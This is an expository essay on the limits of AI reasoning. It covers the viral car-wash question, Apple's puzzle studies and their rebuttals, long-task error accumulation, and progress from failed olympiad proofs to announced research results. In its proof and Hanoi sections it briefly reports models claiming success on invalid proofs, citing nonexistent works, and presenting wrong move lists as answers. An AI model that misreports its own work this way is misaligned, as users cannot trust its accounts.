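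Four days later the company Opper published the largest early test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells access to many models through one gateway, along with tools for adding context to prompts, and the article recommends adding context as a remedy. It did, however, publish the full data. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. Opper then ran every model ten more times.

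| Correct in ten runs | Number of models | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | at least 74% |
| 8 | 2 | 44% to 97% |
| 7 (GPT-5) | 1 | 35% to 93% |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | under 1% to 45% for one correct, 26% to 88% for six |
| 0 | 33 | at most 26% |

The last column gives 95% bounds, one-sided for the models that were always right or always wrong. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 26%. A model with no correct answers in ten runs might therefore still answer correctly in one of every four or five conversations. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The bounds assume independent runs and apply only to this wording of the question.

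The group result is much more reliable than the result for any one model. If all 53 models had a true success rate of 26%, we would expect only about three to fail all ten repeats. But 33 did, so most of those must have had much lower rates. The single run was less informative than the repeats. Perplexity's Sonar passed it and then failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed it and then passed six.

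Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer was not accessible to the 33 models. Jo's experiment contradicts this for at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the car wash 100 metres away and no added instructions, Sonnet chose walking in all 20 trials. When Jo told it to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. Its statement of the task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and about the person in the other three.

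### How well do people do?

Many people replied online that humans would fail the question too. Opper had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. That success rate was higher than those of 46 of the 53 models over ten runs, but much lower than Wunderlich had expected for a question he called trivial.

Wunderlich described GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, as about as reliable as the average person. But the two figures measure different things, because GPT-5's answers varied from one run to the next, while each person answered only once. Most people who chose driving would probably do so again, so the human figure of 71.5% may reflect a large group who nearly always get it right and a smaller group who misread the question or tapped a button without thinking.

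People do better when they have reason to pay attention. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained and paid 22 raters to judge 100 everyday scenarios with a similar hidden requirement, and 96.5% of their ratings favored the action that met it. That figure is somewhat too high as a baseline because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. A fair baseline for the viral question probably lies between the two numbers, depending on whether models are compared with hurried or careful people.

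### A misleading cue, a missing assumption or a bad question

Most of the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel, which suggests that the distance acts as a misleading cue. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Six of the seven favored walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, even though driving is the right choice at every distance. Their preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car pushed them toward driving by a roughly constant amount, which was too small to outweigh a short distance.

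The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favored driving in all six wordings of the question, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the trip was for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. Opper had found the same model right in only one of ten runs. Li and colleagues had read its preference directly from the probabilities of the two answers, without letting it reason first, so the testing method can apparently reverse the result.

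Another explanation is that models do not fill in facts that people leave unstated because they are obvious, such as the car being at home. But stating such facts helped less than this explanation would lead one to expect. When Jo told Sonnet 4.5 what car the user had and that it was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, Sonnet nearly always corrected itself.

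Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, reached a similar conclusion from 1,145 impossible requests to which they had added numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Models that had gone along with a request could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it separately. The low scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues took questions that a strong reasoning model had answered well, made them harder, and kept the ones it then failed.

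The defence that the question is ambiguous has some merit. Someone who really wanted to wash a car would hardly ask it, so a cooperative listener might look for a more sensible meaning. In *The Carwash Test*, Christopher Horrocks (writing as chorrocks) found that Perplexity gave the right answer and added that the user should walk if the question was about getting from a parking space to the entrance. But the failing models in these tests mostly cited fuel and exercise, not another reading. Models also failed on related scenarios that Li and colleagues had checked for agreement among people. When the trip was across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

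### Prompts and modes that change the answer

Jo's instructions can fail when they are part of a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 trials with the instructions alone. When the same instructions were placed inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

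Jo also never tested a trip for which walking was correct, so a prompt that made the model favor driving on every trip would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues guarded against this by writing two versions of each scenario that differ by a few words, with the hidden requirement applying in only one. In one pair, the object to move is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. They tried three kinds of instruction on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by about 4 percentage points.

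Settings inside the same app can matter as much as the choice of model. In May 2026, Horrocks put a slightly reworded question to consumer chatbots for *The Carwash Test, Part II*. With thinking switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking, in identical words. With thinking on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving. Grok 4.3 failed in its automatic mode after thinking for two seconds, but passed in both modes Horrocks selected manually. GPT-5.2 failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft's Copilot, where Horrocks had added an instruction to use only its own reasoning.

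Horrocks scored one answer per setting, so some of these contrasts could be luck. The identical wording across four GPT models is harder to explain by chance and suggests that they shared some part of the system. A screenshot labelled "GPT-5.5" could show either answer, depending on a setting that most viewers never see.

### Did the models learn the question or the skill?

Opper tested early enough to help answer this for some models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered correctly in all ten runs within four days of Kévin's post, which is too soon for their developers to have trained them on the question. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version of Anthropic's top model, had failed every time, so at least one company's models improved on the question before it was famous.

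A perfect score does not establish that a model understood the problem, as GPT-OSS-120B shows. The same explanation plausibly applies to Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, since larger models from the same generation failed. Li and colleagues ran a better test in July 2026, giving paired scenarios to ten models. Sixteen of the scenarios were like the car wash question, in that an object has to be at the destination, but were not famous.

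| Model | Met the requirement in car wash type scenarios | Acted on a requirement that did not apply, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 39% |

The best models had clearly learned more than the answer to one famous question, since they handled new objects and destinations and usually changed their answer when the requirement was removed. Across all 100 scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly better than the human raters at telling the two versions apart. The other nine models were worse than the raters, mostly because they were too cautious when the requirement was absent. Training on the viral question could have raised the scores in the first column, but that alone would not teach a model when to stop applying the requirement.

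GPT-5.4 came out after several models that handled the original question reliably, yet it still missed the requirement in about half of the related scenarios. Progress on this kind of question therefore varied a lot between developers, and newer models were not always better. GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on Google's exam in November 2026 suggests a more general improvement. The exam covers much more than errands and spelling, but memorising the wording of a famous question would do little to raise a model's score.

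## Apple's study of puzzles that reasoning models could not finish

Changing the details of a question, as Li and colleagues did with the car wash, helps show whether a model has learned more than one famous example. Apple researchers had already done this on a larger scale in October 2024. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions.

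Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview dropped 17.5 points, so early reasoning training seemed to reduce the problem without removing it.

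### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025 several of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study that people argued about far outside the field. The researchers wanted tests whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and they distrusted published mathematics benchmarks. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME contest than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on it, which suggested that the older questions had leaked into training data.

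The best known of the study's four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The minimum number of moves is 2ⁿ − 1, or 7 for 3 disks, 255 for 8 and 32,767 for 15.

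In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends on a row with one empty square. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models had no tools and had to list every move. A program replayed the list, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

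On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Claude with reasoning solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, but it solved seven disks in slightly under 80% of attempts and eight almost never, as Marcus pointed out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

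Models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. This drop was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also checked the partial solutions in Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on trying wrong ones. It found the right solution late on medium puzzles and never on large ones.

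Shojaee and colleagues also tested models with a solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt. Following a procedure should be easier than inventing one, yet the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were bad at carrying out logical steps, and suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

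In the checkers half of that test, the procedure was to try every legal move and back up at dead ends, which can take far more steps than the solution itself. The Hanoi procedure produces the correct moves without a search, so the lack of improvement there is stronger evidence than the checkers result.

### Marcus and the press

Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". He had argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it, and he saw the models' failures on the puzzles as a new example. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957. Marcus concluded that models that could not solve it had only a remote chance of leading to AGI.

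*The Guardian* soon ran an opinion piece by Marcus with a headline about "puzzles a child can do", and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the story under a headline that superintelligent AI would not take over anytime soon. A patient child can learn the rules and solve a small tower, but far fewer children or adults could write out 255 moves in a row without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people.

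Marcus acknowledged this weakness and noted that many people fail with eight disks. He answered that we built calculators because people make such mistakes, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. He added that people often fail for lack of memory, which should not be a problem for a computer with gigabytes of it. He also passed on a reply from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, who said that the team was not assuming humans have no limits. Mirzadeh was troubled that models did no better when given the algorithm.

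It is fair to demand that a product be reliable, but reliability is not the same as reasoning. A pocket calculator meets Marcus's standard for arithmetic and does not reason at all. The puzzle results are good evidence that language models are less dependable than ordinary programs, but much weaker evidence that the models' successes elsewhere are an illusion.

### How small errors compound

Part of the collapse occurs because errors compound over many moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all N moves right is pᴺ.

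| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a six in a quadrillion chance of solving the 15-disk puzzle without a mistake. Its accuracy could therefore drop to zero even if it understood the puzzle perfectly, so a sharp drop is poor evidence that a model has reached the limit of its understanding.

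But this formula does not fully explain the results either. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so the success rate at eight should be roughly the square of the rate at seven. Claude solved seven disks in slightly under 80% of attempts, so it should have solved eight in slightly over 60%, but its actual rate was close to zero. DeepSeek-R1's results fit better. It solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which implies a rate of about 3% at nine. At that rate, 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time.

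Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If its error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both, so something made Claude more error-prone on larger towers.

### Testing the objections

The best-known rebuttal was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen wrote it as a joke with Anthropic's Claude Opus, but it spread as a serious reply. The first version wrongly assumed that a model had to write out the whole list again at every step, which greatly inflated its estimate of the tokens needed. It also stated 5 tokens per move while its formulas used 10. Lawsen corrected both errors in a revision.

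The main objection was that the models reached their output limit of 64,000 tokens. At 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, which is under the limit, but 13 take about 82,000. The Claude and DeepSeek models could not have passed at 13 disks or more, however well they reasoned, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of the paper. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

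A more careful critic, who reran the Hanoi test that same month, found some support for this idea. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. This would explain why the reasoning got shorter, and probably why errors became more frequent on large towers, but it doesn't explain Claude's failures at eight disks. The critic thought Claude showed good judgement in not working through the moves, which is rather generous, because Claude still presented the wrong list as its answer.

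The critics were right about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later removed them. They pointed out that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists, so the correction doesn't change the main result for this puzzle.

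Apple's researchers had guessed that models failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs because examples were rare on the web. A critic easily found solutions online, including on Wikipedia, and offered a simpler reason why this 11-move puzzle could be harder than the 31-move Tower of Hanoi with five disks. The Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed routine, whereas a river crossing requires a search among many possible moves. In support of Apple's view, the critic also found that models did much better on the same crossing when the prompt used its traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", so some of their success probably came from remembered solutions.

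Other critics objected to the demand for a complete list of moves. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program is a textbook exercise, so this mostly shows that the models knew the algorithm. Models also failed when the prompt included the algorithm, so not knowing it doesn't explain their failures.

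The more careful critic argued that a person asked for 1,023 moves would sensibly write a program, and that recognizing when to do so is the kind of intelligence people care about. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks for an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Banning tools is reasonable in a study of what a model can do unaided, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the result to predict what AI products can do, because by 2025 many of them could run code. One reader commented on Marcus's article that a chatbot had solved the puzzle with nine disks and animated the solution, so it had probably written a program.

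Lawsen had a smaller complaint about Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so models may have wasted effort on it. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

To check whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. It then failed at eight disks, where it had sometimes succeeded before. Randomness is therefore an unlikely cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

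### The Spanish replication

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep output length from affecting the Hanoi results, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward, in ten trials at each size. They concluded that output limits were only part of the cause.

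They also had two copies of the model take turns, which worsened the results. The pair began to struggle at four disks. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves but shuffled disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. This looks more like losing track of the plan than like an occasional slip, so it is some of the better evidence for Apple's interpretation.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved cases with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The researchers argued that the structure of a puzzle matters more than its size, and that the original study had partly measured the wrong thing.

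The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat held four people. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. The result still shows that a model can repeat a simple pattern almost 200 times without a mistake, so its trouble with the Tower of Hanoi must have a more specific cause than a general inability to produce long sequences.

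*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found the same Hanoi limit of roughly seven or eight disks when Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 had to write the whole solution in one pass.

### Why long tasks go wrong

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later tested models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to make one. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then a series of words, and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they first tested without reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

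If a model gets each step right with constant probability p, it succeeds half the time on tasks that are ln 0.5 / ln p steps long. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. On a benchmark of short questions, the rise from 99% to 99.9% looks like the last bit of progress before saturation, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. METR's chart of task length measures ability in a related way.

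In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation history and found that the more of them a model saw, the more mistakes it made afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could complete in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without writing out its working, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. GPT-5 came out only about seven months after R1, so R1's limit was hardly fixed.

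Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi to test Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They asked for only the first part of the 10-disk solution and scrambled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt gave an exact rule for each move: the position of the last 1 in the move's number, written in binary, determines which disk to move. The models only had to apply this rule, yet their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

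They think that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up along the text until they push the output over to a wrong token. The errors are then related to each other, so the formula pᴺ does not apply. Their replacement has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which an error can go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

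accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose a model completes 100 moves 99% of the time. With independent errors, it would complete 200 moves 98% of the time and 400 moves 96% of the time. Under this formula, the figures are 68% and 25%. Accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly, much as it did in Apple's charts.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks they tried, over about 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also does not quite explain Claude's results. With q at 2, a success rate of slightly under 80% at seven disks would fall to about a third at eight, still well above what Claude achieved. Accumulated errors probably caused much of the collapse, and some loss of the plan or of effort probably added to it.

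### A million moves without an error

If errors build up over a long text, keeping each text short should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the solution for a tower of 20 disks into its 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each call received the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

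For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that ran over 750 tokens or broke the required format, because these were wrong much more often. If p is the chance that an answer is right and k is the required lead, the chance that the right answer wins is at least 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right, then with a lead of three the wrong move wins about once in a billion times. That gives a 99.9% chance of getting all million moves right, compared with practically zero without voting.

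The system solved the tower without an error. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, so the errors that voting had to correct were not entirely random. Meyerson and colleagues had also found beforehand that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, as long as the model did not have to carry the history of earlier moves.

The researchers arguably did the hard part, since they supplied the strategy, chose how to divide the task, and wrote the software that passed the position along. The experiment gives little evidence about whether a model could have organised the work by itself. It does rule out the idea that language models are inherently unable to execute a long procedure exactly, because a weak one did so inside the right harness. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar setup for the Tower of Hanoi and checkers, and has the model write the position after every move so that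 researchers can tell whether it chose the wrong move or recorded the right one incorrectly.

### The 2026 retest

Newer models still hit a limit when they work alone. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. These included three of Apple's four and others such as sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy versions but often dropped by more than 50% past some level of difficulty. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

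Utsho and colleagues inferred that the models rely on brittle shortcuts because their performance dropped abruptly, whereas real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But their own discussion of the Tower of Hanoi uses the formula pᴺ and notes that small errors per move lead to a sharp collapse, so an abrupt drop is consistent with both explanations. Their worked example of a water-measuring puzzle also stops one pour before reaching the goal, which is the kind of error they count against the models.

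The newest models in that test date from late 2025, so its exact limits may no longer hold. The general finding from Apple's study has held up longer than most failure examples. A reasoning model that must write out a long sequence of dependent steps, without tools or checking, becomes unreliable at some length. For a task such as processing a thousand records without running code, the usual remedy is to have the model write a program or to check each step. The study's larger suggestion that there is a fundamental barrier to reasoning has held up poorly, because better models greatly raised the limit on simple long tasks within months and a voting scheme removed it for the Tower of Hanoi.

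## From failed olympiad proofs to solved research problems

AI models overcame their failure at mathematical proofs much faster than the failure Apple's researchers found on long puzzles. In March 2025, the leading reasoning models could not write a single fully correct proof for a school competition. By December 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI had announced a disproof of another, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

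### The test of March 2025

Reasoning models were already doing about as well as top human competitors on contests such as AIME, which ask only for a final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models could also write proofs. They ran the models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release, so no solutions could have leaked into training data. Six models each tried every problem four times, for 144 attempts in total.

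The four judges had been on their countries' teams for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the last stage of selection. Two judges graded the anonymised solutions to each problem. A complete proof earned 7 points, and the maximum total was 42. Petrov and colleagues also gave two of the models a marking scheme and a correct proof for each problem and had them grade the same solutions.

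| Model | Human judges (out of 42) | Claude 3.7 as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

The best average score was just under 5%, and no attempt earned full marks. The models' algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound. Their most common fault was a gap in the logic, and o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial. Models also generalized from a few small cases without proof. In the fifth problem, which asks for every whole number k that makes a certain expression an integer, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave 2 as its final answer.

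Petrov and colleagues blamed that last error on training that rewards one final answer, written in a box. The same explanation fits the guessing from small cases, because if a program checks only the final number, a lucky guess from a pattern gets the same reward as a proof.

Every model consistently claimed success, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know it. Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". They added that training methods like the one behind DeepSeek-R1 might not be enough for work that needs logical precision.

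Davis and Marcus responded on 5 April with *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. They objected to the false claims of success, but did not think the low scores were shameful, since many professional mathematicians have to work hard on these problems. They called getting AI to answer "I don't know" one of the field's most important unsolved challenges. One defender accused Petrov and colleagues of faking the results and posted a proof by o3 as evidence, but Davis and Marcus found that proof was also invalid. When the economist Kevin Bryan suggested that better prompts would help, they replied that he needed evidence, and that nobody has to tell human contestants to think hard.

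### Gold medals in July

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Each system solved five of the six problems completely, just enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded its proofs for the company, while IMO coordinators graded DeepMind's. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, nevertheless said that the organisation could not validate the methods, including the amount of computing and any human involvement.

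The jump from under 5% on the USAMO to 83% four months later exaggerates the improvement, because the contests had different problems and Petrov and colleagues could test only released models. The 2025 IMO was also unusually favorable to AI. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), an IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but this one had only one hard problem, which was among the hardest since 2000. Neither system solved it.

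A revised version of *Proof or Bluff?* gives a fairer comparison because it uses the original USAMO problems. It covers eleven models, the newest released in late May 2025, and the best averaged around 30%. The problems had been public for weeks by then, so leaks might explain part of the rise. One of the newer models also had a new fault. In all four of its attempts at the sixth problem, it cited works the judges could not find.

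### What had changed

Developers had begun to train models on more than final answers. DeepMind described reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data and a collection of good written solutions. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team credited general methods for tasks whose results are hard to check. Its models had also gone from reasoning for about six seconds to about 100 minutes within a year. In the original March test, several models were limited to 32,000 tokens.

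DeepMind's system also explored several approaches in parallel before settling on an answer. Parallel attempts can help a lot if something picks the right one. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of four. Its score is 25% if we average over attempts, as Petrov and colleagues did. If it makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct proof, its chance of submitting one is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

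That would not have worked in March, because the models could not recognise a correct proof. When o3-mini graded its own solutions, it gave them more than 20 times the points that people did. Better checking was therefore probably a large part of the change. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are some evidence for this. It was one of eleven models in the revised USAMO test, and none scored above about 30%. But *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a paper reporting that the model could win gold on the 2025 IMO problems when researchers had it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs.

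In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues wrote about "current" models and said that training methods "may currently" be insufficient, so the July results did not contradict them. They also wrote that closing the gap would take substantial advances, which was true, though the companies must have been making those advances already. Readers would have been wrong to treat this careful measurement of released models as a lasting limit. Davis and Marcus had made no forecast about scores, and their complaint about false claims of success has to be judged on separate evidence.

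After July, sceptics had a new and reasonable argument that success in contests is weak evidence of research ability. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being unable to help any of the research mathematicians there. AI went from a gold medal to a prominent research result in about ten months.

### From contests to open problems

Earlier hints came from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems in four tiers of difficulty. Ajker Patrika's *৩০ শীর্ষস্থানীয় গণিতবিদের চেয়ে বেশি দক্ষতা দেখাল এআই* (2025), a Bangladeshi newspaper article, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the questions by April 2025. Finding a failure at that level already took experts and money. In May, 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley to write problems the model could not solve, at $7,500 per problem, and after two days they had ten.

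Optimists made mistakes as well. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. By the end of the year, though, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without help, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

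In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged current models to be at "about the level of a contest problem". *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) describes how this was out of date by May. An internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Mathematicians had believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with many more such pairs.

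OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August. Finding the results took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Critics in March 2025 had complained that models' proofs were wrong, but this time the complaints were about citations. Scientific American reported that experts had found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

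In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. More than 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*.

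OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced a much broader release on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

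One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about puzzles made of many rules that each link two unknowns. The conjecture is roughly that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that another manuscript lowered the exponent for multiplying large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2, though the new method is not yet useful in practice.

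The October release is unusual among AI demonstrations because OpenAI said how many problems the model had tried. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 gives roughly 9%. This is a crude figure because one group can settle several problems, but the model evidently produced nothing worth publishing on most of the 4,000 problems. An accurate list of thousands of its failures would not be evidence against the 372 groups.

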